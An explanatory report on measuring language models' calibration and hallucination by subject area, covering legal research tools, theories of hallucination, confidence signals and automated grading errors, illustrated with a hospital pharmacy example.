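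Dahl and colleagues also tested self-knowledge directly by comparing the models' certainty with their accuracy. The models' certainty was a poor guide to whether their answers were right unless the researchers recalibrated it afterwards. When a question assumed something that had never happened, the models often gave a plausible answer instead of correcting the assumption.

### Law: research tools with a database behind them

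Companies that sell legal research tools have tried to prevent hallucinations by having a model search a legal database before it answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such products and compared them with GPT-4. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance, and checked every answer by hand.

"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. It counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused, missed the point or gave correct information without a citation. Lexis+ AI was accurate 65% of the time and Westlaw's tool 42%. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of the questions, and the other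 two on about half as many. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but none came close to the "hallucination-free" results that some suppliers had advertised.

The *hallucination rate* here is a share of all questions, whereas the rate in AA-Omniscience, which also covers law, is a share of only the questions not answered correctly. The last column of the table converts the legal results to roughly the AA-Omniscience measure.

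| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of all answers that were not accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 49% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 57% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | at most 23% | about 17% | over 60% | at most 22% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false answers to about the same share of all questions. But when Lexis+ AI lacked an accurate answer, it gave a false one about half the time, while Ask Practical Law AI usually gave an incomplete one. This comparison is only a rough measure of self-knowledge, because an incomplete answer isn't always an admission of ignorance. Some incomplete answers were correct but lacked a citation, and others may reflect a smaller database. Ask Practical Law AI is also much less useful, since it rarely gave a complete and accurate answer.

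The tools' mistakes show why an average score on legal questions is hard to interpret. Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented from the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage. Magesh and colleagues point out that the right legal rule depends on the place and the date, and that a search tool can easily retrieve a similar passage that no longer applies. A tool could therefore be reliable in settled areas of law but unreliable where the law has recently changed.

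None of these products' results includes a confidence score. Citations serve a similar purpose for a lawyer, because an answer with a source looks safer than one without. In the test, the source sometimes didn't support the answer, so a citation can give false confidence. To measure how reliable a signal citations are, an evaluator would have to compare the accuracy of answers with and without them in each area of law.

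## Choosing which subjects to test separately

An evaluator can't test every branch of every field, so it helps to know what makes a model's warnings fail. Researchers have proposed four causes: rare facts, questions that need several steps, training that rewards guessing, and uneven training across fields. Much of the evidence concerns errors in general rather than errors that come without a warning.

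### Rare facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed explanation. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. No pattern links a name to a birthday, so a model that never saw the date can only guess.

Their argument relates writing to classification. Take a model that has only learnt to predict text, and use it to judge whether statements are valid by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above a threshold. Test it on an even mix of true statements and random false ones, and let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The rate at which the same model writes falsehoods then has a lower limit:

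$$\mathrm{err}\;\geq\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is usually small at this stage of training. For each person, one date is the true birthday and 364 are false, so the middle term is tiny. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore write many false ones.

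How many depends on facts that appear only once in the training data, an argument that Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, made first. If 20% of birthday mentions concern people whose birthday comes up only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next mention would concern someone new. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed. With $\mathrm{sr}$ for the share seen once, $N$ training examples and at least $E$ wrong answers per question, the limit holds with 99% probability:

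$$\mathrm{err}\;\geq\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

For 100 million birthday mentions and a share of 20%, the formula gives an error rate of at least 18% minus $\delta$. With a few thousand mentions, the third term exceeds 1, so the formula gives no useful lower bound.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the idea by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. In very simple models trained on film facts, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to 50% as the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%. The same tendency appeared in small neural language models trained on invented biographies.

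Rarity doesn't explain every error. In the journal version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues note that models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles are usually mentioned many times. They suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles.

The theory also does not predict poor self-knowledge. A calibrated model guessing a birthday gives every date a low probability, and this low confidence warns the user that the guess may be wrong. Rare facts worsen self-knowledge only if the model's confidence does not fall along with its accuracy.

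There is some evidence that models' self-knowledge fails on obscure subjects. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which models make more errors as facts become less well known, but their confidence falls too little. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a related problem in multiple-choice questions. Average confidence was between 54% and 59% whether models chose an obscure name or a famous one, but accuracy was 45% when they chose an obscure name and 3% when they chose a famous one. Familiar wrong answers misled the models, and such answers may be most common where the right answer is obscure.

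The effect also varies by model. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), 37% of DeepSeek V3.2's statements about little-known subjects were correct, compared with 48% for well-known ones, while Llama 4 Scout's accuracy barely changed. A proof in a simplified setting and results from small models support the link between rarity and errors, but the evidence linking rarity to missing warnings is only correlational. That second link is still worth testing in medicine and law, where, as *PhantomBench* (2026) notes, rare terms are common and users often can't check the answer.

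### Recall and reasoning

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared factual questions with questions that take several steps to answer. When models had to reply with a single letter, the probability they gave that letter was much worse calibrated on arithmetic problems and expert science questions than on MMLU.

This observation has at least two other explanations. The expert questions are harder, and, as in the Atlas, many models had to choose a letter before working through the problem. When Müller and colleagues let models write out their reasoning and measured confidence by how often repeated attempts agreed, it was well calibrated even on multi-step problems. An evaluator should therefore separate recall from reasoning within each subject, but a gap between them may disappear if confidence is measured differently.

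### Training that rewards guessing

After learning to predict text, a model goes through *post-training*, which turns it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks encourage guessing at this stage. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is the best policy, however small the chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

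Kalai and colleagues also showed how scoring only accuracy can discourage a fix. They had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, but when each wrong answer lost a point, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safer version. Kalai and colleagues propose, but don't show, that developers' choices of this kind caused the overconfidence of today's models.

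The evidence that post-training itself changes confidence is firmer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on about 22,000 trivia questions, before and after post-training, and computed confidence from token probabilities. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training.

Those multiples exaggerate the change a user would notice, because confident right answers also became more common. According to the paper's counts, 3% to 4% of the answers above 95% confidence were wrong before post-training and 11% to 26% afterwards, which is still a serious loss of calibration. The chat format causes part of this loss, but tuned models given the same plain prompts as the originals still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. The exact figures are uncertain because two of the paper's tables give different counts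 for the same original models.

Huang and colleagues also report that agreement between samples became almost useless after post-training, with its AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.51. This can't be a general rule, because Testoni and Calixto got 0.84 from a similar signal in a tuned model on medical exams.

A reward for guessing that applied equally in every subject would do the most harm where a model is most often unsure, though the reward by itself wouldn't make one subject worse than another. Huang and colleagues' study fits this pattern, since confident errors were most frequent on fairly obscure topics.

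### Uneven training across fields

Self-knowledge may differ between subjects because developers give a model far more material, or more feedback, in some fields than in others. This explanation is the obvious one, but it has the least direct evidence. Liu and colleagues found only early signs that self-knowledge depends on the subject. Their evidence comes from two Llama 3 models in Cacioli's trivia study, an original and a tuned version. After allowing for how well each model did the task, the tuned version's confidence was slightly less informative than the original's, and the drop was larger in science than in the arts, history or geography.

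That difference comes from one pair of models, and nobody has traced it to particular training data. In a small experiment on the mechanism, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies several times during training, which made one model's calibration worse but cut its false statements by about 40%. In two other models, the same repetition late in training increased false statements. Extra emphasis on some facts can evidently change both confidence and errors, in directions that are hard to predict from outside.

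### Harder questions or worse self-knowledge?

All four explanations apply only if self-knowledge really differs between subjects. An apparent difference may instead arise because the questions in one subject are harder, use a different format or have more mistakes in the answer key. In Xu and colleagues' results, for example, GPT-4o was badly calibrated wherever its accuracy was low.

Matching on difficulty is a good way to check. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right with 88% confidence, and 50% of hard ones with 80% confidence, whatever the subject. The biology test happens to be mostly easy and the law test mostly hard:

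| | Easy | Hard | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 80 | 20 | 82% | 86.4% | 4.4 points |
| Law | 20 | 80 | 58% | 81.6% | 23.6 points |

The model looks far more overconfident in law only because the two subjects have different mixes of easy and hard questions. If the evaluator weights easy and hard questions equally in both subjects, accuracy is 70%, confidence is 84% and overconfidence is 14 points in each. Any remaining gap would have needed another explanation.

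The evaluator can sort questions into difficulty bands by the share of several other models that answer each one correctly. Using the tested model's own answers would make a question count as hard simply because that model got it wrong. The evaluator can also compute AUROC within each band and compare the results across subjects.

The effect of format can be checked separately by putting a sample of questions from both subjects into the same form. To check the answer key, specialists should review a random sample from each subject without seeing the model's answers. Even a few wrong keys can lower the AUROC noticeably. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 questions right with an AUROC of 0.80, and 10 randomly chosen questions have the wrong key. About nine of its right answers are now counted as errors, though the model was as confident in them as in its other right answers, and the AUROC falls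 to about 0.71. Matching questions by difficulty can't fix this, because other models' right answers to those questions will also be marked wrong, making the questions look hard.

A gap that disappears after matching still affects users. A lawyer who asks the hard questions in the example gets overconfident answers, whatever the reason. Matching shows what kind of problem the evaluator has found, but law may still need its own threshold.

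### From a list of questions to a list of subjects

It's better to start from the questions people will ask the system than from benchmark categories, which their makers chose for other purposes. Logs from an existing service are the best source of these questions. Where there are no logs, future users can write down what they would ask, including awkward questions that rarely come up.

Next, someone who knows the work should mark the questions where a confident error would do the most harm, considering both how serious the error would be and how likely someone is to catch it. A wrong answer that a colleague will catch within minutes is less dangerous than one that nobody will check.

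The evaluator then groups the questions so that failures within a group would all call for the same response, such as a warning, a human check or a ban. The groups need written rules, including one for questions that fit two groups. Two people should sort the same sample separately, and the rules need more work if they often disagree.

Evaluators have to set the subject groups before anyone sees the model's results. Otherwise they can create or hide a gap, even unintentionally, by moving a few questions. Cacioli assigned 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects to groups in advance and left out college medicine, which could have gone under either natural science or applied knowledge. If a result later suggests a better grouping, evaluators can report it as exploratory and test it on new questions.

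### How finely to divide

The subjects in a broad group may have little in common, even if the group's name sounds sensible. Cacioli computed an AUROC for each model in each MMLU subject. If natural science were a meaningful group for this purpose, models that were good at flagging their physics errors should also have been good at flagging their chemistry errors. But the average correlation between two subjects was 0.173 whether they came from the same group or different groups.

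There is therefore no sign that the groups are coherent, but the test was weak. The 1,500 questions were spread over 56 subjects, so each subject had about 27, and a typical model made only about two errors per subject. With so few errors, the figures are noisy and would have low correlations even if the groups were coherent. The small positive correlation is probably there because some models are better than others across all subjects.

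Another of Cacioli's checks, of 47 subjects with enough errors across all models, supports the same conclusion. The applied subjects had an average AUROC rank of 19.6 (1 is best), compared with 21.1 for science subjects and 28.8 for formal ones. The applied subjects weren't significantly ahead of the other two groups combined (p = 0.18), although they were clearly ahead in the main results. A good average for "applied knowledge" is therefore weak evidence about a model's self-knowledge in pharmacy.

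This favours narrow subjects, but each one needs enough errors to measure, which limits how many an evaluator can test. I would split a group only if the parts could lead to different decisions, or if one of the causes above is a reason to expect different results. For example, I would test paediatric and adult dosing separately, but probably not two classes of blood-pressure drug that the same pharmacist checks in the same way.

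### Factors that cut across subjects

Some differences occur in every subject, so testing subjects separately will not reveal them. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave models the same 7,494 MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to include an expression of certainty with each answer, and crowdworkers who reported being fluent in the language rated how certain GPT-4o's answers sounded.

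When GPT-4o sounded certain, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin, with the other languages in between. It also sounded certain more often in Mandarin (80% of answers) than in English (42%). Together, these rates give about 5 confident errors per 100 answers in English and 14 in Mandarin, even though overall accuracy differed by only 5 points (81% and 76%). The questions were the same across languages, so a breakdown by subject would not have shown this difference.

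Some of the gap may arise because software translated the Mandarin questions and the researchers collected those answers five months after the English ones. The models also date from 2024. But bilingual volunteers relied on strongly worded answers more often in Japanese (79% of the time) than in English (66%), so the same wording can carry different risks in each language.

Question type, jurisdiction and date need the same treatment. Testoni and Calixto found differences between questions about definitions and questions about procedures, and the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested sometimes relied on law that no longer applied. In practice, evaluators should give every question a subject and a set of tags, then report results by subject and, separately, by tag. Finding problem areas that match no subject or tag requires the search methods described later.

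### Example: a hospital pharmacy assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers staff questions about medicines, and its pharmacy has a log of 4,000 telephone queries from the past year. Two pharmacists remove patients' details, read a sample and mark the questions where a confident wrong answer could cause serious harm before anyone noticed.

Their first list has about 30 groups, mostly classes of drug. They merge the groups that would lead to the same decision, which leaves ten. Many queries fit several groups, so each query goes in the first row of the table that applies. A question about a newborn's antibiotic dose, for example, goes under children.

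| Subject | Share of log | Reason to test it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 3% | Few queries, but an overdose can kill |
| Children and newborns | 11% | Doses depend on weight, and small slips can multiply a dose by ten |
| Pregnancy and breastfeeding | 4% | Evidence is often thin, so the right answer may be "not known" |
| Blood thinners, insulin and opioids | 14% | The margin between a useful and a harmful dose is narrow |
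| Mixing and diluting injections | 12% | Staff act at once, and many answers need a calculation |
| Interactions between drugs | 13% | Many pairs are rare, and a missed interaction gives no visible sign |
| Doses in kidney or liver disease | 10% | The answer depends on test results that the query may omit |
| Antibiotics and other anti-infectives | 9% | Local guidance differs from national guidance and changes often |
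| Other adult doses and side effects | 12% | Mostly common facts, useful for comparison |
| Storage, supply and stock | 12% | Errors are usually cheap and easy to correct |

The pharmacists can't also use the log to decide how many questions each subject needs. A random sample of 1,000 queries would contain only about 30 on cancer drugs, and a model that was 90% accurate on those would make perhaps three errors. The pharmacists keep the subject and plan to write extra questions for it. They do the same for queries that ward staff might type at night but would never have phoned in.

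Each question also gets five tags: whether it needs recall, calculation or judgement; whether the medicine is common or rare; whether the question is in English; whether it involves a foreign product or guideline; and whether the guidance has changed in the past two years. Combining every tag with every subject would produce 480 cells with about eight logged queries each. The pharmacists therefore choose one combination in advance, calculations for children, because a confident error there is plausible and dangerous. They report the other tags across all ten subjects together.

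## Asking for confidence and grading answers without creating false differences

Once the hospital's pharmacists have sorted their questions by subject, they need a signal of the model's doubt about each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. They choose a signal, word the request, decide whether the model may decline, extract the number from the reply and grade the answer. Any of these steps can go wrong more often in one subject than in another, and in the results these errors look just like a difference in self-knowledge.

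### Choosing a signal

A stated confidence number is the easiest signal to collect, because any model that replies in text can give one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two alternatives on 99 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
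| Number stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability of being right, requested afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the first two rows are too close to separate. Agreement did worse partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra samples repeated four of DeepSeek's wrong answers and two of Sonnet's. A subject full of popular misconceptions would therefore look bad on this signal in particular. So might a subject where the right answer has many phrasings, if the software counts different phrasings as disagreement.

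Stated confidence doesn't always work so well. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten confidence methods on 11 models, most of them older. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.84 for the probability of the answer's tokens. An evaluator can't pick the best signal from published rankings and needs to run a small trial on the model in question.

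Token probabilities don't depend on how a model uses a number scale, but many commercial services don't reveal them. The probability of a whole answer also falls as the answer gets longer. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.95, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.90 and a ten-token answer 0.60. The model will therefore look less certain in a subject whose answers are long case names than in one whose answers are single numbers. Averaging over the tokens removes this effect, but *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that it can introduce a new bias. *Score × Decoder* (2026) describes one such bias, in which fluent, formulaic answers get a higher average whether or not they are right. Across questions, this average had a slightly negative correlation with correctness in a chat model (−0.15).

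Xia and colleagues also found that, under most methods, confidence barely changed when a model gave an answer with a different meaning. These confidence scores may reflect little more than the question's difficulty. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues set the confidence in every answer to the average success rate on its question, regardless of the answer, and still got an AUROC of 0.83. Such scores will do well in a subject that mixes easy and hard questions, and poorly in one where all the questions are about equally hard.

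A model can also show doubt by withdrawing an answer. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a keep-or-withdraw test that 20 of the Atlas models had taken. After most of the 524 questions, the model was also asked whether it would bet on being right. The main measure was how much more often a model withdrew wrong answers than right ones. Withdrawing an answer is closer to a real decision than giving a confidence number, but researchers can't adjust the threshold afterward.

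The models' rankings on this test were unrelated to their rankings by stated confidence in the Atlas. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96% of its wrong answers, which suggests little uncertainty about its answers, yet its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.765. Gemma 3 12B passed Cacioli's check that its withdrawals tracked its errors, but its stated confidence was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.505.

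Gemini's result on the first test is less certain than it looks, because the model made only 24 errors. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, puts the number of errors needed to certify that a model keeps nearly everything at 35 to 139. The paper's first version and two companion papers contained mistakes that changed their headline results, so only the corrected classifications are usable. Even so, an evaluator has no reason to expect a result from one probe to hold for another. The main test should use the signal the finished system will use, and a second kind of signal as a check.

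### Wording the request

The Atlas prompt sensibly labels both ends of its confidence scale, with 0 as "pure guess" and 100 as "certain", but models use few of the values in between. Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

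Clustered confidence scores can create a false difference between subjects. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 95 to nearly every answer in pharmacology but varies between 90 and 95 in geography. Most pairs of correct and incorrect pharmacology answers are then tied, so the AUROC for that subject will be close to 0.5. The model may be better at recognizing its pharmacology errors than its AUROC suggests.

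Dai and Wang got a more informative signal from a scale of 0 to 20. The improvement was small for GPT-5.2 (from 0.92 to 0.95 on their efficiency measure) and larger for Llama 4 Maverick (from 0.82 to 0.89). That measure comes from meta-d′, which doesn't suit the four-option questions and open mathematics problems in their tests. The result is a good reason to pilot the shorter scale before adopting it. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't help, because the models' ratings still clustered near the top.

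Small changes in wording also affect reported confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for its probability again, once with a paraphrase and once by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. Confidence moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Between four and nine of the 99 answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a system using that threshold would have treated them differently.

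In Xia and colleagues' tests with ten prompts, a model's probability that its own answer was true had a typical spread of 0.05 to 0.07 on two of the datasets. Stated confidence varied less, by 0.01 to 0.02. The larger spread is similar to the changes that Meyer and colleagues saw, even though Xia and colleagues called most methods robust to rewording. However, Xia and colleagues reworded the instruction to answer the question, while Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence.

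Evaluators should therefore use the same prompt wording for every subject. If they tune the prompt on law questions and then use it for every subject, law may score higher for that reason alone. It takes little extra work to repeat some questions from each subject with a second wording. If a gap between subjects changes direction with the wording, it isn't dependable. The model should also have the same opportunity to reason before answering as it will have in use.

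### Permission to decline

In the AA-Omniscience prompt, Jackson and colleagues tell the model the question's topic and category and ask for an answer without explanation. They also tell it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. This lets them measure whether the model declines to answer when it should, which they couldn't do if they forced it to answer.

The prompt doesn't say how much better declining is. Under the benchmark's net score, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, but a model that hasn't seen the scoring rule has to choose its own threshold. One of Cacioli's tasks tells the model that a right answer earns full credit, a wrong one earns nothing and declining earns a quarter. Leaving aside the task's third option, a hint at half credit, a model should decline when its chance of being right is below 25%.

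If the prompt doesn't state the stakes, the model's threshold for answering may differ between subjects. Developers often train models to be careful about medicine, and labelling the topic as health may prompt that caution. The hallucination rate would then be lower in health than in engineering even if the model were equally good at recognising its errors in both. The wording of the option to decline also matters, as Guo and colleagues found when they relabelled it.

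Letting a model decline questions can also distort AUROC, because a declined question has no answer to grade. Suppose a model would make 100 errors in a subject, 60 with lower confidence than all its right answers and 40 with the same confidence as its right answers. Its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. If it declines the 60 doubtful questions, only the other 40 errors remain and the AUROC falls to 0.50. Declining those questions is good behavior, but it makes the subject look worse than one where the model guessed instead.

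It's therefore best to ask the questions twice, in separate conversations. In one run the model has to answer and give its confidence, and in the other it may decline. The first run allows a fair comparison of AUROC, and the second shows how the model behaves when it can decline.

### Extracting the number: the 980 missing values

Software usually extracts the confidence from the model's reply. In the Atlas, Cacioli's program looked for the word "Confidence" followed by a number. If it didn't find that, it took the first whole number from 0 to 100 in the reply, and if there was none, it recorded 50.

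For OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, the program entered 50 for 980 of the 1,500 questions. The first version of the Atlas treated these values as the model's own. It reported an AUROC of 0.530, close to chance, and the most variable confidence of any model, and presented the two together as a distinct kind of failure. The smaller GPT-oss-20B had done much better, so Cacioli also inferred that how a model is trained matters more than its size.

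The second version withdraws both claims. The raw replies show that GPT-oss-120B never gave a confidence of 50, so every 50 in its data came from the program. On the 518 questions where the model gave a confidence figure and a readable answer, its AUROC is 0.800.

The false result follows from simple arithmetic. Let $m$ be the share of missing values and $A$ the AUROC on the genuine ones. Assume that accuracy is the same in both sets, as it nearly was here (90.0% and 89.6%), and that every genuine figure is above 50. A pair of two genuine answers scores $A$ on average, and a pair of two missing ones is a tie. A genuine right answer always beats a missing wrong one, and a missing right answer always loses to a genuine wrong one. The measured AUROC is then

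$$(1-m)^2A+m(1-m)+\tfrac{1}{2}m^2$$

With $m = 0.65$ and $A = 0.80$, this gives 0.54, very near the published figure.

The share of missing values also varied by subject, from 59% of the natural science questions to 74% of the factual ones. By the same formula, this difference alone would separate two subjects with the same true AUROC by only about 3 points, because so many missing values pull both scores close to 0.5. The gap can be larger when fewer values are missing. If 5% are missing in one subject and 50% in another, two true AUROCs of 0.80 become 0.77 and 0.58.

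Excluding the missing values, as the second version does, is much better than inventing them, but it doesn't fully fix the comparison. If a model fails to give a number mainly on particular kinds of question, the remaining questions aren't a fair sample. Cacioli advises against interpreting GPT-oss-120B's results by subject. An evaluator who notices the problem during the test can ask the questions with missing values again.

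A program can also extract the wrong confidence score from a reply. DeepSeek-R1's replies include its reasoning, and on 82 questions the Atlas program took a provisional confidence from that reasoning instead of the final one. The effect was tiny (an AUROC of 0.769 instead of 0.766), but it could be larger in subjects where a model reasons at length.

Reading the answer itself involves the same choices. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examined the scoring programs of eight multiple-choice benchmarks with images. One question asked whether an industrial part was defective, and a model replied that the object was a nail. The benchmark's program matched this reply to the option with the most similar spelling, "Yes", and marked it correct.

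Hasan and Lwowski scored the same replies from five small open models under different rules. When a reply was unreadable, choosing the closest option instead of marking it wrong raised accuracy by 21 and 22 points for two models. It made no difference for the other three, which always gave a clear letter. Marking unreadable replies wrong can undercount correct answers, since 17% of a sample of 110 such replies stated the right answer in words. Stronger models follow formats better, so the effect will usually be smaller for them. Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting how often replies break the format and giving results under at least two scoring rules. A report comparing subjects should give both separately for each subject.

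### Grading: the scorer that penalised long answers

Multiple-choice questions can be graded with an answer key, but open-ended questions need a person or an automated grader to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Sixty-one used an automated grader, and only 14 of those checked it against human judgement.

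In Cacioli's TriviaQA study, the original scorer accepted an answer if it matched a listed answer exactly or was at least 85% similar in spelling. This works for a bare name but fails when the name sits inside a sentence, because the extra words lower the similarity. Cacioli compared the scorer's results with 1,200 human judgements and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it penalised models that wrote longer answers.

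Cacioli added a rule that accepts any reply containing a listed answer as consecutive words. Agreement with the human graders rose from 0.76 to 0.86, and the new rule wrongly accepted few answers (1.4%). Measured accuracy rose for all four models, by up to 13 points.

The correction overturned the study's main finding. Earlier versions had reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, with the four models in exactly opposite orders on the two measures. After the correction, Mistral 7B fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was. The correlation between the two rankings went from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA, and it was zero on Natural Questions. The weakest subject also changed for one model, Gemma 2, from geography to science, though the two are almost level.

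Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792 when the grading improved. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen. If grading errors are unrelated to confidence, they pull AUROC towards 0.5, so removing them should raise it. If they tend to fall on low-confidence answers, they can raise AUROC. Mistral must therefore have tended to have low confidence in the answers that were wrongly rejected, and the scorer had given it credit for doubting answers that were right.

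Answer length often causes this kind of bias because it can affect both the confidence signal and the grade. When Santilli and colleagues used length alone as a confidence signal, it was competitive with real methods if the grader compared wording, but came last if a language model did the grading. Graders that compare wording are therefore a particular risk for subjects with long answers.

Simple grading rules can also accept wrong doses. On the spelling measure that Cacioli's scorer used, "15 mg daily" and "1.5 mg daily" are 96% similar, so a tenfold dosing error would pass. The rule that accepts any reply containing a listed answer would pass "either 5 mg or 50 mg" when the right dose is 5 mg. In the TriviaQA study, about 18% of the answers that the corrected scorer still rejects are right, and this rate varies by a factor of 2.4 between models.

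### Grading with another model

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash originally graded AA-Omniscience, and it agreed with human graders better than the other models Jackson and colleagues tried. The grader receives the question, the reference answer and the reply. A reply that admits ignorance counts as not attempted, even if it then mentions the right name as a possibility.

Some of the grader's rules affect certain subjects more than others. Section and version numbers must match exactly, which matters most in law and software. Amounts have more leeway, but the prompt's examples conflict. In one, 100.2 million is correct when the reference is 100 million, while in another, 28.1 million is only partly correct when the reference is 28 million. Partly correct answers don't count as hallucinations, so how the grader resolves this conflict could change the hallucination rate in subjects with many numerical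 answers.

Jackson and colleagues don't report the grader's accuracy by domain. Suppose a model faces 500 questions each in health and law, and in both it gets 300 right and 100 wrong and declines 100. If the grader is perfect in health but rejects 10% of the right answers in law, the results are:

| | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | 300 | 270 |
| Marked incorrect | 100 | 130 |
| Declined | 100 | 100 |
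| Hallucination rate | 50% | 57% |
| Net score | 40 | 28 |

The model seems to know less law and to admit its ignorance less often, though neither is true.

Wrongly rejected answers lower AUROC just as wrong answer keys do, so even a grader that is equally accurate in every subject can create a false gap between subjects. If a share $f$ of the answers marked wrong are really right, and the grader rejected them at random, the measured AUROC is $(1-f)A+\tfrac{1}{2}f$, where $A$ is the true AUROC. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 in two subjects and the grader rejects 5% of right answers. In a subject where the model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, the grader adds 45 false errors to 100 real ones, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.71. In a subject where the model gets 600 right, the grader adds 30 false errors to 400 real ones, and the measured AUROC falls only to 0.78, so the model's confidence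 looks worse in the subject it knows better.

The formula also shows that the loss grows with the true AUROC, so poor grading can hide a real difference as well as create a false one. Ilia and Aziz observed this with seven confidence signals. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the best signal had an AUROC of 0.92 with human grades. Its AUROC fell by an average of 0.11 with good automated graders and 0.22 with mediocre ones, while the worst signal's fell by 0.07 or less. Graders with similar overall accuracy also produced different rankings of the signals, because the rankings depended on which answers were misgraded.

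A language model is usually a better grader than a rule that compares wording. Santilli and colleagues found this when they compared both methods with human judgements of 450 answers. But the model's verdicts need checking on each new task. When Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check short biographical claims against Wikipedia, it marked 20 claims as contradicted, and a manual review overturned 15 of those verdicts.

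### A checklist

- **Keep every raw reply.** Cacioli could find and correct both errors because the original replies still existed. Keep the prompts, model versions, reading rules and grades with them.
- **Count missing values by subject.** Report how many replies lack a readable answer, lack a confidence figure or give a number outside the scale. Never fill a gap with a default value. Ask again, or leave the answer out and report how many are missing.
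- **Have people grade a random sample in every subject.** Include answers that the automated grader accepted as well as those it rejected. Meyer and colleagues reviewed only the TriviaQA answers marked wrong, which can't reveal wrong answers marked right. The graders should know the subject and see neither the model's confidence nor the automated grade.
- **Report both kinds of grading error for each subject.** These are the share of right answers rejected and the share of wrong answers accepted. Ilia and Aziz could tell good graders from bad ones with about 100 human-graded answers for each model and question set, though other tasks may need more.
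- **Sort the disagreements by cause.** In *MIRROR* (2026), a person checked 420 automated labels without seeing the scores and disagreed with 42. Only one was a real labelling error; the rest included ambiguous questions and replies that the software had misread, which need different remedies.
- **Use at least two kinds of signal.** A stated number and token probabilities make a good pair where both are available, and sample agreement can replace the probabilities where they aren't. Two wordings of the same request count as one signal. If a subject is weak on only one signal, report which one.
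- **Recompute the comparison with a second grading rule.** If the order of the subjects changes, settle the disputed answers by hand before drawing any conclusion about the model.

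## How many questions each subject needs

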